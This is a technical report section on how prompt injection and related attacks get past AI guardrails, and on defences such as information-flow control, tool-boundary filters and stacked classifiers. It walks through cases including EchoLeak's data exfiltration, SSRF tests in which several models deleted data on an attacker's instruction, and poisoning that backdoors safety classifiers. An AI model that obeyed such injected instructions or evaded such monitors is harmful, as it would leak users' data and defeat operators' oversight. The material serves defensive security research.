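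## How attacker-controlled input reaches the parts that are not language models

A detector that inspects exactly the text the protected model receives can still leave much of a deployed system exposed, because databases, browsers and the guardrail's own software also process what an attacker sends. A file name, a link or a training example can make these components do what the attacker wants, even though they can't follow instructions written in English.

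### Fields the attacker writes directly

Suppose a recruiter's AI assistant opens a job application attached to an email. The applicant chose the application's text, the file name, the display name on the email, the links and the document's author field. Software may copy the file name into a log, a folder path, a database query and the model's prompt. A guardrail that inspects only the document's text does not check the file name before any of these uses.

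An uninspected file name can carry a prompt injection into the prompt. The database query is open to an older attack called SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to send commands to many databases. If the software pastes the file name into the text of a command, the database may execute part of the name. As in prompt injection, trusted and untrusted text share one string. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two, but a program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database treats the value only as data.

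In April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw of this kind in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to language models and can run guardrails on them. The maintainers explained that the gateway mixed each caller's access key into the text of a database query when checking whether the key was valid (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure*, 2026). Attackers could use the flaw to read the database and possibly change it (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, 2026).

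Attackers didn't need a valid key to exploit the flaw, which was in the check meant to keep strangers out. Exploitation began within 36 hours of disclosure. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for action. The attack didn't require any text to reach a model, so even a perfect injection detector would not have stopped it.

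### Text that a language model produces

Assistants often pass a model's text to software that has more access than the user. For example, when a customer asks a shop's chatbot about an order, the model may copy the order number into a database lookup. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a publicly reported case in which the lookup did not check whether the order belonged to the customer. The order numbers were predictable, so the person who found the flaw could obtain other customers' email addresses and delivery details. Each question read like an ordinary customer enquiry, so a detector that looks for hostile wording would have little to flag.

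The August 2026 study describes eight classic web vulnerabilities that attackers can reach through a language model. The model usually passes the attacker's text or values to a component that accepts them without enough checking, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

| Component | What can go wrong | Basis for the example |
|---|---|---|
| SQL database | runs a query that reads or changes data the user should not reach | earlier research |
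| Browser | runs a script contained in the model's answer | a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat site |
| Template engine, which fills in web pages | executes the model's answer as code | earlier research |
| Command tool | runs an extra command added to a legitimate one | a demonstration on a tool for Amazon's cloud |
| Record lookup | returns somebody else's record | the shop chatbot |
| Assistant's memory | stores a false entry sent through the user's logged-in browser | constructed scenario |
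| XML parser | opens a private file or internal address named in a document | constructed scenario |
| Web-request tool | contacts a service that outsiders cannot reach | constructed scenario, then tested |

In the DeepSeek demonstration, the input contained the script only in encoded form. The model decoded it, and the chat page ran it in the user's browser with access to the user's session. A filter searching the input for scripts would have missed this one unless the filter decoded the text first. A check on the output could have caught the script, and the page could have prevented it from running by displaying the answer as plain text.

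In the command-tool example, a developer opens a file from a shared code repository in a coding assistant, then asks for something harmless, such as a list of storage folders. Hidden instructions in the file make the model add a second command to its tool call, and the tool runs both. The attacker may have no network access to the tool, because it often runs on the developer's own machine. Snyk researchers demonstrated this flaw (CVE-2025-5277).

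In the memory scenario, a malicious web page makes the user's browser send a false entry, such as a fraudulent payment address, to the assistant's memory without involving the model. The model reads the entry later, perhaps during an unrelated task. A guardrail that checks only the current conversation would miss the attack entering the system.

### Testing the web-request route

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a test application in which an assistant answers questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool fetches any web address the model supplies, and the application deliberately has no code to check those addresses. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users and events. Outsiders can't reach that service directly, but the assistant can.

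The attacker in the test can use the chat, post concert reviews, and guess common administrative addresses. In four direct attacks, the attacker supplies an internal address in the chat and tries to get the model to fetch it. The first tries to find out whether a service is running, the second to read user records, the third to delete data, and the fourth to delete data through an address that returns an empty reply. The fifth attack puts the instruction in a review that the assistant reads when an innocent user asks about a concert.

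The researchers tested seven models in April 2026, with ten attempts per model for each attack. The first four columns of results come from a version without special restrictions. For the last column, the developer's instructions list the addresses the model may fetch and tell it to refuse all others.

| Model | Find a service | Read records | Delete data | Delete data, empty reply | Review, with address restrictions |
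|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 280 direct attempts, 143 succeeded. A model's resistance to one action did not reliably predict its resistance to another. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records and Gemini never helped to find a service, but both deleted data every time.

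For the first three attacks, an attempt counted as successful only if the assistant both fetched the address and reported the result to the attacker. The table may therefore understate how often the assistant contacted the internal service. For the empty-reply attack, the researchers checked a log to see whether the request had arrived.

The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but not conclusive. Each set of ten attempts ran within a single conversation, so earlier attempts could influence later ones, and Claude's refusals did become shorter as the attempts continued. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not optimise their attacks against each model, and they treat the resistance of newer models as something that could change with the prompt or provider.

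The address restrictions reportedly stopped every direct attack on every model. The indirect attack, a planted review, still succeeded in all ten attempts on Llama by presenting an internal address as newly permitted. Without the restrictions, it had succeeded in six of ten attempts on Llama and five of ten on GPT-oss. The increase on Llama doesn't establish that the restrictions made the model more vulnerable, because the researchers had added text to the attack to overcome them, and ten attempts per condition are too few to rule out chance.

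The list of addresses was part of the model's instructions, so the model itself had to apply it, although the study describes the list as stopping forbidden requests before the model's reasoning could act on them. An attacker could therefore try to persuade the model not to apply the list. If the same allow-list were enforced in ordinary code, the code would check the address against it whatever the review claimed.

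Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also reviewed what the validators in Guardrails AI, an open-source framework for checking a model's inputs and outputs, cover. They found that the validators mostly did not apply to their attack classes, the exception being one that rejects specified kinds of SQL expression. They did not measure the validators' performance, so they give no catch rate. A better text detector wouldn't close this gap, because an internal web address may look harmless and an order number doesn't reveal who owns the order. A check needs information about the network or the user's permissions to recognise these attacks.

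### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. To exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, an attacker had to get past three checks with one email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the email together with confidential documents. Instructions in the email make the model put confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image without anyone clicking a link, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

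| Check | What it inspected | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | the email | the wording resembled a request to a human colleague |
| Link filter | Copilot's answer | it removed links in the usual notation but missed an alternative one |
| List of permitted sites | the address of the image | a permitted Microsoft service could fetch other addresses for the attacker |

The first failure was evasion, a general problem with trained classifiers. The other two were failures of fixed rules, and bypassing those rules took no persuasion. The link filter and the display software used different definitions of a link, a mismatch similar to a detector and a model reading different text. The list of permitted sites restricted where the browser could send its request, but not where the Microsoft service could forward it.

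*EchoLeak*, by Aim Labs, which discovered the attack, reports that it could expose anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved files, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The official entry for CVE-2025-32711 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes a CISA assessment from 14 June 2025 that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the NVD rated it 7.5.

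EchoLeak was a working demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's widely used Copilot, but no data is known to have been stolen. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. Most of the technical account comes from Aim Labs, which also promotes its own guardrail against such attacks. Microsoft's official entry describes the flaw in one sentence, which confirms that an outsider could obtain information through Copilot but doesn't explain how each check failed.

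### A score that a language model writes

An online shop might have a language model read each refund request and write a fraud score from 0 to 1. Ordinary code then pays the refund if the score is below a threshold. The code can't follow an instruction in the request, but the model bases the score on text the customer wrote.

A guardrail built this way blocks a text *x* when

*J*(*x*) ≥ τ,

where *J* is the score from the language-model judge and τ is the threshold. The attacker can't change τ, but can change *x* and therefore *J*(*x*). Suppose τ is 0.7 and added text can lower any score by 0.2. Every hostile text that originally scored from 0.7 up to just below 0.9 can now pass. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.5 to compensate, but would then also block harmless texts that score between 0.5 and 0.7.

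The HiddenLayer report *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) showed that prompt injection could defeat detectors in OpenAI's Guardrails framework that compare a judge's confidence score with a fixed threshold.

The same problem affects labels. If a language model marks a support ticket "low risk" and a rule then lets the request through, the text of the ticket has influenced the rule's decision. Code can check that the label is one of the permitted values or that a score lies between 0 and 1, but these checks can't show whether the model applied its criteria or followed the attacker's instructions. A diagram that shows only the final rule would wrongly suggest that the guardrail doesn't depend on the language model.

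### Logged traffic used for retraining

A company might retrain its email detector each month on messages that the detector flagged and messages that employees later marked as harmless. This helps the detector recognize new attacks, but outsiders wrote many of the messages. An attacker could therefore send messages that, once used as training examples, cause the retrained detector to make particular mistakes. This kind of attack is called data poisoning.

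The attacker may want the classifier to miss hostile texts or to flag harmless ones. False flags can stop a service from working and may lead its operator to switch the detector off. Either way, the damage appears only after retraining, when the original messages may be weeks old.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) tested this kind of attack on a method for responding to new jailbreaks. In that method, the defender collects a few examples, uses a language model to generate many variants, and trains a safety classifier on them. An attacker who contributes some of the original examples may therefore influence many more training texts than they wrote.

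The experiments used Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safeguard model, and Gemini models generated the variants. The training data also included 3,000 harmless samples from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In one attack aimed at causing false alarms, a 1% poisoning rate made the classifier fail almost completely on harmless questions in the targeted format. The attack affected questions in other formats much less, so an operator who tested only those could miss the fault.

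One per cent of a 20,000-message training set is only 200 messages. An attacker can easily send that many emails, but the operator must also select them for training, with labels that serve the attack. How hard this is depends on who assigns the labels and how many messages they review. The result also concerns a safeguard model, so it is only indirect evidence about encoder classifiers, although both learn from labelled examples.

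Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger is present. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a backdoor that makes a model label harmful prompts as safe. A detector with such a backdoor could do well on ordinary tests, which are unlikely to contain the trigger.

Filtering training data with an existing guardrail may leave enough poisoned examples for an attack to work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested four guard models on data used to train agents. AprielGuard, the most sensitive on web tasks, caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms on clean data. By the paper's count, 372 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain, and 225 had been enough in earlier tests to give the attack a meaningful success rate. On a second dataset, the strictest guard caught only 20.8%, leaving 158 of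 200 poisoned examples.

These tests involved training agents rather than detectors, but the filtering method would be the same. They also point to a problem with using a detector to clean its own training data. The examples it misses end up in the next version's training data, possibly labeled "harmless".

The experiments don't show whether anyone has poisoned a deployed injection detector through its logs. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, because a poisoned classifier's mistakes may look like ordinary errors. The sensitivity to new examples that makes poisoning possible also let retraining improve Prompt Guard 2 quickly, so banning retraining would give up a large benefit.

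### Flaws in the guardrail's own code

Guardrail software also contains ordinary programming errors. A developer might download a guardrail configuration file from a forum and load it without reading it. In some versions of Guardrails AI, loading the file could let its author run code on the developer's computer.

The GCVE (2024) record for this flaw, CVE-2024-45858, covers versions from 0.2.9 up to 0.5.10. When the framework checked XML files, it passed Python code inside them to a function that executed it. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8. CISA's assessment from September 2024 lists a proof of concept, but the record contains no evidence of attacks on users.

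The attacker's input reached the framework's file-handling code without having to pass an injection detector. Somebody had to load the malicious file, so a hostile message to a chatbot would not normally have been enough to take control of the server. The flaw was serious for developers who used files from strangers.

A later flaw affected the installation of validators from the Guardrails Hub, the framework's online library. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists versions through 0.6.7 as vulnerable. Each validator package included a description file that could name a script to run after installation, and the installer ran that script without proper checks. An attacker who could publish a package could run code on the computers of developers who installed it.

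LiteLLM had a related problem in a feature that lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python. Administrators can test the code on the server before putting it into use. The test function was supposed to run the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but the code could escape. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-40217, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 and reports that the default Docker installation ran the gateway with full administrator rights. An attacker normally needed an administrator's key to reach the test function.

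Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code as Root* reports attempts to exploit this flaw. The lab's honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks, logged 569 requests to the test function between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Of these, 520 were identical probes sent on the first day, when the fix appeared. The requests contained 47 different guesses at the administrator's key, including the example key from LiteLLM's documentation, which would have given the attacker access to any installation that still used it.

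More dangerous requests followed in May. Zenity Labs replayed two captured attacks on a vulnerable server in its lab, where one read the server's secrets and the other ran a command. The report documents real attacks on decoys but no confirmed theft from a LiteLLM user.

The sandbox relied partly on a list of forbidden words, and the successful attacks assembled those words only while the code was running. Keyword rules for prompts have the same weakness, but the consequences were worse here because the uninspected result was executable code. LiteLLM replaced the sandbox with one based on RestrictedPython, a tool for limiting what Python code can do. The advisory's text recommends version 1.83.11, but according to both its list of affected versions and Zenity Labs, the fix was in 1.83.10.

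A separate flaw, CVE-2026-59821, affected guardrails in live use. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-59821*, versions before 1.82.0 did not apply the test function's sandbox when a privileged user created or updated a guardrail. That user could therefore run code inside the gateway and possibly read its secrets.

The NVD entry for CVE-2026-45758 describes an attack on the guardrail software itself. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. Researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

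This was an actual attack. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes it to a worm that steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages. The security company Gurucul, relaying the maintainers' advisory, traces the compromise to an employee's stolen GitHub access token, which the attacker used to start automated processes in the project's code repositories. A check on prompts could not have stopped this, because the hostile input was the software package.

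The maintainers found no requests from the malicious version to their own infrastructure and no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems. The malware could still have stolen credentials from the computers where people installed the package and sent them elsewhere. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to replace every credential the computer could access and to check their GitHub account for unauthorised changes.

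## Checks on actions, and how detectors are combined

Attackers can exploit the code around a language model, but developers can also use that code to limit what a successful injection achieves. An action check applies a rule about which actions are acceptable, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

### Permitted tools, arguments and destinations

The simplest rule is a list of tools the assistant may use. An assistant that only summarises emails doesn't need to send mail or make payments, and if software removes those tools, no injection can make the assistant use them. The list has to be final before the assistant reads any untrusted text, or an injection could influence the list. In a defence called Tool Filter, a language model chooses the tools at the start of the task, based on the user's request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025)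 reports that Tool Filter cut successful injections on AgentDojo from 152 to 20.

A list of tools can't stop an attack that uses the same tool as the task. An assistant that must email a summary needs its email tool, so the check must also cover arguments such as the recipient's address or the size of a payment. Progent, one such system, writes a policy for each task from the user's request and checks every call against it, according to *CapLite* (2026). *AgentArmor* (2025) says Progent also uses tool results to update the policy. This makes the policy more flexible, but indirect injections arrive through tool results.

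Operators can also limit outgoing connections at a lower level, by letting the machine that runs the assistant contact only a short list of destinations. This covers connections that don't appear as tool calls, as long as they start from that machine. A permitted service that forwards requests can still defeat the list, as happened in EchoLeak. The list also doesn't restrict what the assistant sends, so if the assistant can send a colleague a lunch invitation, it can also send them a payroll file.

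### One email task under information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as software uses the data. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, uses two labels. One records whether the data is trusted. The other lists the people who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data *x* and *y* into *z*, code sets the new labels:

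*z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

where ∩ keeps only the people on both lists. Code then checks each tool call against two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call with consequences only if untrusted data had no part in choosing it. The reader rule allows the assistant to send data only to people who may read it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise three recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the budget to an outside address.

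| Item | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | yes | anyone |
| Progress report from Ana | no | the user, Ana, the manager |
| Budget from Ben | no | the user, Ben, the manager |
| The attacker's email | no | the user, the attacker |

An ordinary agent puts all three emails into the model's context. From then on, everything the model writes is untrusted, and only the user may read it, because nobody else is on all three lists. If the model follows the attacker's instructions and tries to forward the budget, the call breaks both rules and the code blocks it, however the attacker worded those instructions.

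However, the user's own task now fails for the same reasons. The model decided to send the summary after reading untrusted text, and the manager is not on the attacker's list of readers. FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails away from the model that chooses the actions:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and calls the tool that fetches emails.
2. Code stores the untrusted parts of the emails in variables. The planning model receives only the variables' names.
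3. The planning model asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise those variables. Code stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable. Code replaces the name with the stored summary and its label, then checks the call before making it.

The planning model has read only trusted text when it chooses the tool and the address, so the call satisfies the trusted-action rule. Separating the two models this way is called the dual LLM pattern.

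### Harm that the policy allows

The second model still reads the attacker's email and may obey it. It can't call a tool, but it writes the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes it return an empty summary. An attacker could also make it report that a late project is on schedule, or add a link to a fake payment page. The manager would then receive that summary from a trusted colleague, and every tool call would comply with the policy.

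The attacker might also expose private information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the policy in which a tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules, which lets users share information deliberately. But if one of the three emails were confidential between the user and Ben, an injection could make the summary quote it in full, and the trusted-action rule would let the summary go to the manager. Requiring the message text to be trusted as well would prevent this, but it would also block the task the user asked for.

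Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as scheduling any meeting it requests. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no to whether there is a request. A policy can then let the planning model act on that answer, because a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The attacker may still control the answer, as well as the meeting details that the second model extracts. This matters little for a calendar entry, but if the question were whether to approve a refund, controlling the answer would let the attacker decide the outcome.

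The formal guarantee also falls short of complete secrecy. Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data the assistant passes directly to an outsider but not what the outsider can infer from the assistant's choices. For example, if the assistant opens one website when a medical result is positive and another when it is negative, the owner of both sites can learn the result without receiving the file.

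### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's four simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the number of successful injections in a separate test.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
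| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings with equal weight, task completion was 84% for the unprotected agent, 50% for FIDES with checks, and 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. But a better model can't fix every failure, because many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

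The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled data and counted successful attacks. They labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the test shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not whether an operator would label everything correctly. They also inspected AgentDojo's reported successes by hand and removed some. In some removed cases, the policy had blocked the tool call. In others, the attacker did something the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a web address or changing the text of an answer.

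CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan even earlier. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request, a special interpreter runs it under security policies, and a quarantined model handles untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues consider its guarantees comparable to those of FIDES, but CaMeL's plan can't change in response to tool results. The privileged model also has to write code for reading those results before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that developers therefore need to document the format of every tool's results in advance.

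Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack and stopped every injection. An undefended agent completed 83.0% in their own runs. The two figures are not fully comparable, because they could not completely reproduce CaMeL's results and copied its published scores. They also found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

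Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Deployed agents often ask a person to approve each consequential action, while benchmarks let the undefended agent act freely. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often each agent would have to ask for approval. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, gives the planning model the rules and labels so that it can plan around them. The results below are for o3-mini on AgentDojo.

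| Agent | Tasks completed without asking | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary with labels, asks when a rule fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, the policy saves work, but no people took part in the test. The counts assume that a person would approve every call in a successful task, and the claim that no attack succeeds assumes that the same person would stop every malicious call. Prudentia also allowed no successful attacks and required no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites where unprotected agents followed injections in 15% to 61% of cases. The users' tasks there were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planning model never needed to read untrusted text.

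Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email contains ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement makes the whole email trusted, so a user who overlooks an eleventh instruction authorises that too.

### Language models as filters at the tool boundary

Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a much simpler defence, which they call firewalls. A Minimizer removes unnecessary private information from a tool's arguments before the call. A Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove any suspected injection before the agent reads it. Both filters are prompted language models. The Sanitizer reads the hostile text directly, so an attacker can try to hijack it, as with any judge. Because the agent reads the Sanitizer's output, the Sanitizer could also pass on an injection in its own words.

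On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the results looked better than CaMeL's.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take these scores partly as evidence that the benchmarks are flawed. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Other tasks count as failures if the agent sends the right message and then an extra one. After repairs, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

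They found a larger fault in Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and then counts their use as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The attacks were also too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a stronger test that starts with a standard AgentDojo attack. If that fails, the test uses templates that disguise the injection as trusted background information, and then a language model that revises the attack for up to ten rounds with knowledge of the defence. On the Slack tasks, the standard attack never succeeded against the Sanitizer, but the full sequence succeeded 30% of the time. PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model, failed 75.5%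 of the time. They claim that this strategy bypasses all existing defences, but their published comparison covers only these two, not CaMeL.

### Why two detectors may miss the same attacks

Operators often add a second detector in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. If each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

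Independence is unlikely when both detectors learned from similar examples. Suppose 10% of attacks read like routine office requests. Each detector misses 82% of these and 2% of all other attacks, which still makes 10% overall:

0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.10.

Even if the misses are independent within each group, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.82² + 0.90 × 0.02² ≈ 6.8%.

The second detector therefore removes about a third of the misses rather than nine-tenths. An attacker who notices the pattern will write only office-style requests, and 67% of those get past both detectors. This is one reason the stacked detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second* gave so little security.

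False alarms rise as well. If each detector flags 1% of harmless inputs, a system that blocks any input flagged by either detector blocks up to 2% of harmless inputs. In the earlier example of 100,000 inputs that include 100 attacks, one detector catches 90 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. If misses are correlated as above and false alarms are independent, two detectors catch about 93 attacks and raise about 1,988 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real falls from about one in 12 to about one in 22.

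Requiring both detectors to flag an attack removes most false alarms but lets the attack through if either detector misses it. Averaging their scores is a compromise in which a high-confidence score from one detector can outweigh an uncertain score from the other.

GuardNet averages the scores of three small neural networks and blocks a text if the average reaches 0.65. One network raises few false alarms, another catches more attacks, and the third sorts text into fourteen attack types and a harmless class. Neves and colleagues discarded an earlier combination because it repeated the false alarms of its most sensitive member and flagged a third of harmless texts.

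The final version had an F1 of 0.92 on 50 texts that the developers generated, some of which may resemble the training data. On 200 prompts from an outside collection, it had an AUROC of 0.747 and a best F1 of 0.714. At that F1, it caught 85% of harmful prompts and flagged 53% of harmless ones. Judging by the published rates, half of those prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.667. GuardNet's averaging therefore added little on this collection, although the collection tests harmful requests more than injections.

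### Choosing detectors for each input

SCOUT tries to use each detector only where it is likely to be right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, describe the steps:

1. The system finds the ten most similar inputs in a set of 400 examples, for which it has a record of every detector's verdict.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, uses these records and the new input to predict which detectors will be right.
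3. The selected detectors vote, with more weight for those that have been more reliable.
4. If the vote is too close, GPT-4o acts as the judge, provided that the small model expects it to be right.

The test set contains 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. More than half of the attacks are in a category of deliberately well-hidden injections.

| Detector | Hidden attacks missed | Tool-related attacks missed | All attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
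|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 65.1% | 52.4% | 65.1% | 26.7% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 36.3% | 0% | 23.1% | 32.8% |
| AlignSentinel | 59.6% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 19.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.6% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o judge | 13.7% | 21.4% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
| SCOUT | 9.6% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Several detectors are weak against the hidden attacks. A specialist can help with the tool-related attacks, where the DeBERTa classifier caught all of them and the judge missed about a fifth. A plain majority vote among seven detectors, excluding the judge, missed 25.1% of all attacks and flagged 28.2% of harmless inputs, both worse than the judge alone. Three of the seven were classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, so they probably often made the same mistakes.

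SCOUT missed 16 attacks, while the judge missed about 30. SCOUT also took 40% less time, but it flagged 14 harmless inputs, compared with 4 for the judge. Adding two more detectors to SCOUT's pool reduced the false alarms but raised the share of missed attacks from 6.3% to 10.2%.

On three outside benchmarks with two judges, SCOUT missed fewer attacks than the judge in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks and the judge missed 0.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who target the routing. This is a serious gap because the small model that selects the detectors is a language model and reads the suspect text.

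### Cascades and Anthropic's classifiers

A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and sends only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the cheap detector costs *c*₁ per input, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of inputs goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms, but it never receives the attacks that the first stage missed. Operators therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept many unnecessary referrals.

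*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic moved to such a system for blocking jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's previous system checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers could get the model to replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two checks with one classifier that reads both, then tried arrangements that used less compute.

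In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
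| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system was the cheapest by far. A linear probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model answers, and refers about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for a referred case combines both:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

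Combining a probe with a text classifier also helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts by human testers, the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier blocked more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which makes every pair's results look better, but the probe and classifier did almost as well with equal weights.

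The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The bounty testers had not found one for the third system either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The tests also concern users who ask for dangerous knowledge, so they provide little evidence about harmless-looking instructions in a document.

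### Who has the last word

When a fixed rule and a language model both check an action, the guarantee depends on how the software combines their verdicts. Let *R* mean that the rule allows the action and *M* that the model approves it. One arrangement is

allow the action if *R* and *M*.

Here the model can only add restrictions. An attacker who completely controls it still can't get a forbidden action past the rule, and can at worst make the model block legitimate ones. The alternative is

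allow the action if *R* or *M*.

Letting a model waive a rule is useful because the model can recognise the rule's false alarms, but it also means that an attacker who hijacks the model can get any action past the rule. For example, a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts "unless the model judges the payment legitimate" does not guarantee that those payments will be blocked.

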